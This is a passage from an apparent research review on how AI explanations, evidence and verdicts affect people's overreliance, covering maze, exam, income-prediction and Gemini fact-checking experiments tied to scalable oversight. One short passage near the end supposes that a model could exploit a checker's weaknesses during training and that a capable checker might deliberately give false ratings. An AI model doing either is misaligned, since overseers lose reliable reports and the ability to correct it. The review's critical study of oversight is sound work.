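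Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's answers. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked, only 5% of those given explanations mentioned using them to test the AI's reasoning, and 9% said the highlights helped them read faster. For exam questions, 2% mentioned checking. Free-text answers probably understate such habits. Participants' ratings of the AI's help also had little to do with accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% called the help useful when a researcher had chosen the highlights and the runner-up appeared only when the AI's confidence was low, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

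### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, develop the idea, mentioned earlier, that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On this view, overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable habit of mind, since people can accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task alone. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking take little effort compared with doing the whole task.

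In an invented example, a person earns 10 cents for finding the exit of a maze, and the AI names the right exit 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 cents on average for no effort. Solving an easy maze takes effort that the person values at 1 cent, and solving a hard one takes 4 cents' worth. If the AI draws its path on the maze, following the line with one's eyes costs half a cent. If the AI lists its path in words ("left, up, right"), following it in a hard maze costs as much as solving the maze. Someone who finds that the path is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, must then solve the maze anyway. Assuming that solving and checking always lead to the right exit, the three options are worth:

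| Value in cents, after subtracting effort | Accept the AI's answer | Solve the maze alone | Check the AI's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, path drawn | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Hard maze, path in words | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Hard maze, path drawn | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Hard maze, path in words, reward of 50 cents | 40.0 | 46.0 | 45.2 |

In the easy maze, people do better by working through the maze than by blindly accepting the AI's answer, with or without a drawn path as an explanation, so there is no overreliance for the explanation to remove. In the hard maze, blind acceptance is the best option unless the path is easy to follow or the reward is large.

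### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored without help in pilot studies. Its explanation was a path to the exit it named. When the AI was wrong, that path always went through a wall, so anybody who followed it carefully would notice the mistake.

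When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Drawing the path on the maze made no measurable difference at either size. In hard mazes (50 by 50), it clearly reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. A written version of the path did not help at any size. Paying people 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

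The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. People chose repeatedly between doing a maze with the AI's bare answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the offer moved up or down after each choice. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for a written one. At ten cents per 100 credits, that is just under two cents a maze. They also gave up more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones. These results are useful support for the theory because they measure how much work an explanation saves separately from how often people follow wrong answers.

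In one version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. This is the most striking result, but it needs more caution because only 15 people used this version, and a system that could detect where its own path broke the rules could have discarded the answer. The result confirms that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but it doesn't show that a real AI could explain its mistakes so helpfully.

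Mazes also suit the theory unusually well. Before using them, the researchers had preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. They ended both early because no large effect appeared. They later reasoned that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy to skim, and many participants reported skimming. That may be correct, but whenever explanations don't help, one can say afterwards that the task was too easy or that the explanation took too much work to follow, unless someone has measured the effort beforehand.

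In response to Bansal and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance because judging the sentiment of a review was too easy for them to save any work, and the arguments about exam questions were too complicated to be worth checking. This doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong verdicts with explanations than without them. An explanation that nobody checks should leave behaviour unchanged, as the written maze paths did. But a list of turns is not very persuasive, whereas the explanations of exam answers were arguments for a conclusion. The theory of effort therefore seems to need the further assumption that reasons can make an answer more convincing to people who don't check them.

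### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes from the maze result, claiming that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

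The argument is based on an idea from computer science, that some problems are slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Checking a path through a maze is also quick, because the time needed grows only with the path's length. The check can be one-sided, because a path that crosses a wall proves that the AI's route is wrong but doesn't rule out another route to the same exit.

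Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether it is positive overall. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia can be enough to answer a factual question. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format of an explanation matters less than whether it contains what the person needs to confirm the answer.

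Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. Of the 24 where it didn't, 21 showed no complementarity, and in the other three people achieved it just as well without explanations. All five that allowed verification showed complementarity. The split is clean, but the researchers sorted the studies after the results were known, and some placements are open to dispute. One of the five successes is a trivia game that Bansal, Fok, Weld and colleagues had earlier listed among experiments without complementarity, because the AI was better than top human players.

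Fok and Weld's claim also fits the route-finding experiment described earlier, in which full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones. But every step of a route or maze is visible, whereas doctors, lenders and teachers often have to predict something that nobody can confirm at the time. If Fok and Weld are right, no explanation will help much with such predictions. The theory of effort doesn't require so strong a claim, since people might still learn from an explanation that makes one part of the decision easier to check.

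### Explanations shown after the answer

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people the AI's answer first and an explanation second, to separate their effects. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

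| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong and the student had first disagreed with it, accuracy was 34% both before and after students saw the explanation.

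Participants were told that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. Their own accuracy stayed well below that, but the gap is misleading. The researchers got the 76% by combining one model's results on a large test set with another's on 16 puzzles. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 (52%) of the 206 cases where students initially disagreed with it. Students were right in 50% of those cases after seeing the AI's answer, so accepting it every time would have gained them almost nothing. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, and people who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to reconsider.

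A second study gave 100 students similar puzzles and showed any explanation together with the answer. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. Unaided students got 25% right, students with the AI got between 54% and 61%, and no form of extra information measurably improved on the answer alone. Students who read written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.055). Readers have to translate a written explanation back into shapes before they can check it, as with written directions through a maze.

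Exam questions produced a very different result. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions, of which the AI had answered six correctly:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation from Bansal and colleagues' experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
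| Explanation written by ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, a combination that designers of explanations want but seldom achieve. They were also the only kind of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60%. However, each group had only 20 students, and only four questions tested whether they could catch a mistake. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes. One is probably a copying error, so the result for mistakes is less certain than the result for accuracy.

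This result is compatible with the theory of effort, because a reader can compare a written argument with the written question. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had used the same kind of question as an example where explanations were too complicated to check. The quality of the explanation probably matters as much as the task. Bansal and colleagues had deliberately written arguments for wrong options in the same tone as those for right ones, which would make mistakes hard to notice. A language model's argument for a wrong option may contain a visible mistake, or may lay out the question so clearly that the reader can solve it. These are guesses, because the researchers didn't measure how long people spent checking or what they noticed.

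### Explanations written to persuade

If unchecked reasons can make an answer more convincing, more persuasive reasons might strengthen that effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether students would pass a class. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case, either alone or with an explanation in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or modelled on propaganda and logical fallacies. In the propaganda style, it described a young executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

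Accuracy did not measurably differ among the four conditions. People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Mildly persuasive explanations also increased reliance, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. With propaganda, reliance fell back towards the level for the prediction alone, perhaps because people found the style ridiculous.

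An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, as do the accuracy results. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so accuracy stays level only if agreement rises about 2.3 times as much on wrong predictions as on right ones (0.7 ÷ 0.3). The measurements aren't precise enough to confirm that ratio, but they show no sign that explanations helped people tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

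Fok and Weld would expect this result. GPT-4o's explanations mostly repeated facts that participants could already see, such as a student's absences and study time, and added why each one mattered. Participants couldn't use these explanations to confirm that the student had passed. The increase in reliance again suggests that explanations can persuade people as well as save them effort.

People may also mistake something easy to check for a sign that the answer is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. Some participants saw both assessments and the overall verdict. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the verdict more often, although the researchers had set the AI to be right on 75% of the cars whether or not its assessments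 agreed. When the two disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Comparing the assessments took almost no effort, but an easy check helps only if its result depends on whether the answer is right.

### Right first answers that people gave up

The clearest harm an explanation can do is to lead someone to abandon a correct answer. The experiments on reviews and mazes couldn't measure this because they didn't record what people decided before seeing the AI's answer. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's verdict and had them decide again. About half also saw a chart of how much the car's features had counted towards the verdict. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong half the time.

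On average, each person changed about 1.0 right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice lowered accuracy by 0.4 cars out of 12. This could happen even if wrong verdicts were no more persuasive than right ones, because people who are usually right start with more correct answers than mistakes. If participants had judged 62% of the cars correctly at first, they would have disagreed with about 3.7 of the six wrong verdicts and 2.3 of the six right ones. Switching 27% of the time in both situations would then produce almost exactly the reported numbers. On that assumption, the results are what we would expect if participants couldn't tell good advice from bad.

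Explanations had little measurable effect on these changes. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching from right to wrong was 0.105, or about 0.3 more such switches per person. With 200 people, that could easily be due to chance. For switching from wrong to right, the correlation was only 0.039.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a statistical model of participants' questionnaire answers that explanations have two opposing effects. People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with changing more answers from right to wrong. Once the model accounted for these attitudes, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer such changes.

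The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not how much people trusted the AI or held it responsible. Participants filled in the questionnaire after judging all 12 cars, so accepting several of the AI's verdicts could well have led them to report more trust in it. The model is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about how explanations could mislead people, but the experiment's direct comparison neither confirms it nor rules it out.

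As one safeguard, the paper recommends having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's explanation. Every participant in this experiment had already done so, and they still gave up about one right answer each. The charts may have helped little because they showed how much each feature had counted but not what similar cars had sold for, which people would need to check the price. Fact-checking experiments have tested that kind of help by showing people evidence without a verdict.

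## Fact-checking AI-written sentences: evidence without a verdict

A few lines from a reliable source can settle many factual claims, so fact-checking is well suited to giving people evidence and letting them reach their own verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of AI help for people checking sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini. Only search results with quoted evidence made people measurably more accurate. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest with this evidence, the combined verdicts were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the round with evidence was open to people who had done the task before.

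Developers use people's ratings of AI answers to train and test AI models. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, training may reward convincing mistakes. Jain and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for the challenge of keeping human checks useful as AI outperforms people at more tasks. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were in, Bridgers (2024) explains that the team at Google DeepMind began with facts because false statements are a realistic safety problem that people already find hard to catch, and because accuracy is less a matter of opinion than quality is.

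### How the AI checks a sentence

The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority's label as correct.

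The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks by skilled people. It first splits a sentence into separate claims. A sentence about strawberries, for example, might claim that they contain vitamin C and that they provide much of a person's daily need. The checker then searches the web for each claim and selects quotes, for instance that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. It explains what the quotes imply for each claim and rates the sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate.

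The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The AI's verdict was the majority verdict of these runs, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence could not fall below 0.5 because the runs gave only two verdicts. Confidence matched accuracy fairly well, so the AI was wrong more often when its runs disagreed.

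### Giving people the uncertain sentences

In the first round, 475 online workers checked the sentences by searching the web, with no help from the AI. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, so the researchers could score both the individual ratings and the majority vote on each sentence.

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences with AI confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
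| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Unaided people, individual ratings | 75.1% | not reported |
| Unaided people, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI above 0.62, people's majority vote otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |

(An appendix gives the majority vote on all sentences as 84.7%, without explaining the difference.)

The AI was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The combined system therefore used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and people's majority vote for the rest. This was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = .012) but small, at about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918.

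With this division, the combined system would reach only about 93.5% accuracy even if people judged all 280 sentences correctly. Those sentences are 15% of the set and account for nearly half of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, but the other 125 or so are on sentences that people never see.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it, so the system might gain less on new sentences. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

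### Ten ways to show the AI's work

In the second round, the researchers tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. This looked unpromising because the people were more accurate than the checker on those sentences.

The researchers divided online workers among ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI's search queries and their results, and a third group also saw the quotes the AI had selected as evidence, with links to their sources. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". All the groups could search the web, and those with AI help read a warning that the help might be misleading. Nobody recorded a first decision before seeing the AI's output, so these are all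 one-step workflows.

The main results, for individual ratings of the 280 sentences, were:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no measurable change | no measurable change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | no measurable change | higher | no measurable change |
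| Verdict and confidence | no measurable change | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no measurable change | 84% | lower |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no measurable change | no measurable change |

("Higher", "lower" and "no measurable change" are relative to people without AI help. The paper gives the unaided overall figure as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in several others.)

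Only the display of search results with evidence raised overall accuracy (p = .023). It improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. Displays that combined the verdict with reasoning improved accuracy more when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The p-value of .023 needs some caution because the researchers compared nine displays with unaided work and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. The lack of detectable harm also doesn't rule out harm, since only about 110 of the 280 sentences had a wrong AI verdict. Judging by the standard errors the paper reports for other displays, the true effect of evidence on those sentences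 could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10.

### When showing the verdict would pay

The overall accuracy of people shown the evidence, reasoning and verdict implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points where it was wrong. At those rates, the fuller display improves on evidence alone only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

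The choice of display therefore depends on which cases people receive. Jain and colleagues make this point about their own system, which sends people only the AI's least certain cases, where its verdicts are unusually unreliable. But if people's behaviour stayed the same on easier sentences, an AI right more than about 76% of the time would be more accurate alone than people using either display. Showing people the verdict would then be the best option only within a very narrow range of AI accuracy.

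### Passages from Wikipedia or an explanation from ChatGPT

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern with a weaker AI and harder claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and half were false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

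One group of workers saw only the claims. Along with the claims, a second group saw ten paragraphs that software had retrieved from Wikipedia, a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw two opposing explanations. ChatGPT based its explanations on the retrieved paragraphs, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
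|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | not reported | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Two opposed explanations | not reported | 73% | 56% | not reported |

Passages and explanations led to almost the same overall accuracy, but people with explanations took less than half the time and did far worse when ChatGPT was wrong. Like the evidence that Jain and colleagues later tested, passages helped people when the AI's verdict was right and didn't make them worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People with explanations were 8 points more accurate than people with passages on the claims ChatGPT judged correctly and 19 points less accurate on the rest, so the two groups would tie if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time. This is close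 to the 74% for Gemini's sentences. The AI's accuracy was somewhat above that point in the first experiment and well below it in the second, which may be why evidence had a clear advantage only in the second.

Each group had only 16 people, so the estimated differences among the forms of help are imprecise. People shown passages or explanations were less accurate than ChatGPT alone, which was right 78% of the time.

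Search results alone did not improve the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters, whereas retrieved passages raised accuracy by 14 points in Si and colleagues' earlier experiment. This is probably because Si and colleagues' unaided workers saw only a claim and mostly guessed, while the unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' Gemini experiment could search the web. A page of search results therefore gave raters little they couldn't find alone. The relevant quotes selected by the AI apparently gave them more, perhaps because people's own searches had missed those quotes or had buried them among other results.

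Evidence also has weaknesses. The ten Wikipedia passages contained everything needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time, and people were less accurate when something was missing. They also tended to be more confident after reading passages than after reading an explanation, even when they were wrong. People may feel well informed after reading ten passages even if none contains the information they need.

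### Two arguments instead of one

Showing people both sides is another way to avoid pushing them towards one verdict. In both experiments, this helped people when the AI was wrong but removed most or all of the benefit they got when it was right. Si and colleagues found that people who saw two opposing explanations were right on 56% of the claims ChatGPT had misjudged, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation for ChatGPT's verdict. On the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly, seeing both explanations lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%.

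A language model can argue for a false claim by inventing support for it. ChatGPT supported the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by wins simply by stating that he does, and opposed it by correctly ranking him fifth. Readers who saw both arguments but no source had little to help them choose. Sometimes the flaw was visible in the weaker argument itself, as when the argument against the claim that Neptune has "more than 13" moons cited the planet's 14 moons as a contradiction.

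In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments for both sides had no measurable effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have ignored the arguments because this display had twice as much text as the next longest one. The researchers also had not trained the checker to argue for both sides, so a system designed for debate might do better.

### Can people guess the hidden verdict?

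People who saw evidence did not see the AI's verdict, but they could often have guessed it. The quotes came from a run of the checker that had reached the hidden verdict, which was the majority verdict across runs. When several runs had reached it, the researchers showed the quotes from the best-rated one. If all the quotes contradicted a sentence, readers could infer what the AI had concluded.

Evidence may therefore help more because people have to compare the source with the sentence themselves than because the AI's verdict is hidden. When they see only quotes, they can notice that the source covers a different year or only half of the claim. A finished argument makes that comparison for them. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking, because a short quote takes little effort to check and there is no ready verdict to accept instead. The experiment didn't record which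 quotes people read, so this explanation remains a guess.

Some evidence suggests that people read sources less when they are also given an explanation. In an experiment with 208 people, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, presented claims with an AI's verdict and its confidence, with two source documents one click away. Among participants given no further explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given different kinds of written explanation. Explanations did not measurably change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

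All these participants saw the verdict, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens without it. But a pilot suggests that evidence can draw attention away from an AI's verdict. In the pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether claims were true, with no time limit, and people concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. In the final version, people used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36%, a larger gap than in most of the experiments with lay participants described so far. However, they could decline a verdict without giving the right answer.

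### Time and money

All nine displays made Jain and colleagues' raters slower than unaided raters. Search results alone slowed them most and brought no benefit. Evidence also slowed them considerably. An employer might get more accurate ratings for the same money by asking another unaided person to rate each sentence, since majority votes were more accurate than individual ratings. The researchers did not compare this with showing evidence at equal cost.

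The study also tested whether paying for accuracy would change the results. In extra groups, people earned double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people offered this bonus, those who saw evidence were right on 72.4% of the 280 sentences and those who worked unaided on 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .35). The groups with AI help worked a week later than the unaided group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

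The bonus did not eliminate overreliance either. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, perhaps because anyone can solve a maze with enough effort. A rater who works harder on an obscure sentence may still find nothing that shows whether it is true, and may then rely on the AI.

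### How much of the 91.3% came from practice

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so the researchers ran an additional round with evidence. Everyone who had taken part before could join, and 264 people did. On the 280 sentences, their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and their majority votes 84.5%. These majority votes, combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, produced the 91.3%.

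This 91.3% was significantly higher than the 89.3% from the first round, when people had no AI help (p = .001). But the two groups worked at different times, and the later one could include people with more practice, which could explain much of the gain. Practice is an unlikely explanation for the advantage of evidence within the second round, because its ten conditions ran side by side.

A third round lets us estimate how much. The researchers again opened the task to the whole pool, and this time ran an unaided group alongside three groups with AI help.

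| Round and display | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Combined system, using majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no help | not reported | 89.3% |
| Second round, no help | 69.3% (elsewhere 67.3%) | not reported |
| Second round, evidence | 73.3% | not reported |
| Additional round, evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Third round, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third round, evidence | no measurable difference from no help | 90.5% |
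| Third round, evidence, reasoning and verdict | no measurable difference from no help | 89.3% |
| Third round, the same with confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Unaided people in the third round raised the combined system from 89.3% to 90.3%, half of the full gain to 91.3%. Their individual ratings were also only a point less accurate than those of people who had the AI's evidence in the additional round.

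The number of votes may account for much of the remaining difference. The third round had only 3.6 votes per sentence, while the comparison between the first and additional rounds used more, up to 5.5 on average. People who saw evidence in the third round had the same display as those in the additional round, and probably at least as much practice, but their votes brought the combined system only to 90.5%. The display can't be the reason this was 0.8 points lower than in the additional round. If extra votes would have helped the unaided group as much, practised people without any AI help would have brought the system to about 91%.

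This calculation may overstate the effect of practice. The third round came after the additional round, so its unaided raters may have been more skilled than those in the additional round would have been without evidence. People with evidence improved by only about 2 points between the second and additional rounds, which suggests that practice had not yet made a large difference. The additional round had no unaided group, which would have been needed to settle the question. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be one reason for the high accuracy.

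"Practice" may cover several things. People who kept returning to the task may have been better at it from the start. Raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and many had probably used the AI's output in earlier rounds. In Green and Chen's experiments, people became better at judging risk on their own after seeing a model's estimates for other cases. Raters who had seen which sources the checker searched for and quoted may similarly have learned to search the same way. If so, the evidence also helped the unaided group, and comparing the two groups in the third round understates its value.

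In the second round, the full display with confidence left overall accuracy about the same. In the third round, it lowered practised people's individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). As people improve, the AI's correct verdicts fix fewer of their errors, and its wrong verdicts can overturn more of their right answers. Even so, practised people remained more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so every version of the combined system beat the AI alone.

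People who use an AI for a task don't always get better at doing it alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news items, each a headline with an image, and discussed them with a chatbot. Accuracy rose by 21% on the items they discussed, but unaided accuracy on new items, tested straight after the discussions, was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Tests before the discussions showed no significant change.

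The chatbot had instructions to persuade people of the right answer, while the fact-checking raters spent much of their time finding and comparing sources. That difference could explain why the raters improved and the people who talked with the chatbot got worse. But each test in the news experiment had only a few items, and tiredness after a long conversation may have lowered the scores.

### Fewer mistakes left for people to catch

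Dividing cases by confidence works only if the AI can identify sentences on which people are more accurate than it is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, found few such cases with a newer AI. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers 1,886 items, including factual questions, long documents, hard academic problems and conversations in which someone might be lying. They left out one set of factual questions when combining verdicts, because the AI was right on 98.3% of it and people's majority vote was right on 81.7%.

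On the rest, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the combined system 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were, and on the tests of deception its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The study had little chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so it doesn't establish that the combined system was more accurate than the AI alone.

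On the items where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose 17 points when the AI's first choice was right and 5 points when it was wrong, though the 5-point gain was not statistically significant. Nobody tested evidence without answers on these items, so we don't know whether it would have helped people catch more of the newer AI's mistakes.

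Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if they catch few mistakes. An AI checker may have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training, and a sufficiently capable checker might deliberately give false ratings. These risks are reasons to want an independent check, but they don't show that people are accurate enough to provide one. The researchers also argue that people must have a say in whether an AI acts in line with human values, which is separate from checking facts.

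Better AI also makes it harder to know who is right. In the fact-checking study, a verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three trained people. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but the labels for the 280 hardest sentences may contain more mistakes. If the online workers tended to make the same mistakes as the trained people, the scoring would overstate the workers' accuracy and understate the AI's.

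Experts can be unreliable judges too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers had hidden test claims with known answers among these, most of them altered to be false. Unaided, the specialists got only 60.8% of the test claims right. They then reviewed challenges from a series of increasingly capable AI agents, which had to support any disagreement with evidence. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims was 90.9%.

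That gain doesn't show that evidence alone would have been enough, because the agents also gave verdicts and reasons, and the specialists could reconsider their earlier answers. Like the alerts in German breast screening, the challenges appeared only when the AI disagreed with the existing answer. Each challenge gave specialists something specific to check in reports where a single claim can take hours to verify.

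## Fact-checking compound claims: following the AI's steps one at a time

The Gemini fact-checker splits a sentence into smaller claims before it looks for evidence. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a compound claim better when they work through such a list one claim at a time. Doing so did not improve accuracy overall, and the 233 online participants were most accurate when the AI gave only its verdict on the whole claim. When that verdict was wrong, people who worked through the steps gave better answers than people who only saw the AI's list of steps, but they did worse when the AI was right.

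### One claim, three checks

One of the claims was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty created to extend the multilateral trading system to the service sector, and that all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are parties to it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split this into three checks:

1. The GATS is a treaty.
2. It was created to extend the multilateral trading system to the service sector.
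3. All members of the WTO are parties to it.

For each check, software retrieved three documents from Wikipedia, and a second language model used them to answer "true" or "false". Here all three answers were "true", so the AI correctly rated the whole claim "true".

A designer can reveal this process at two levels. What He and colleagues call "global transparency" shows the overall plan, which lists the checks and the AI's answer to each. This lets people see how the AI reached its verdict but gives them no reason to believe the answers. "Local transparency" shows the documents behind each step, so people can test an answer. If someone doubts that every WTO member is a party to the GATS, the plan shows only that the AI accepted this, but the documents for the third check might settle the question.

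### Four versions of the task

Every group used a two-step workflow, in which people could give "uncertain" as their first answer but not as their final one. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people should decide before or after seeing the verdict. It varied how they reached the first decision and what appeared beside the verdict:

| Design | Before the AI's verdict | Beside the AI's verdict |
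|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The whole claim, with all the documents on one page | Nothing more |
| Plan shown | The same | The three checks and the AI's answers to them |
| Stepwise | The list of checks, then each check with its own documents, to be answered in turn | The three checks, with the AI's answers and the person's own |
| Stepwise with ratings | The same, plus a rating of each document | The same |

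The ratings were "useless", "partial support", "full support" and "contradiction". The researchers added them as a form of cognitive forcing, to make people read each document carefully.

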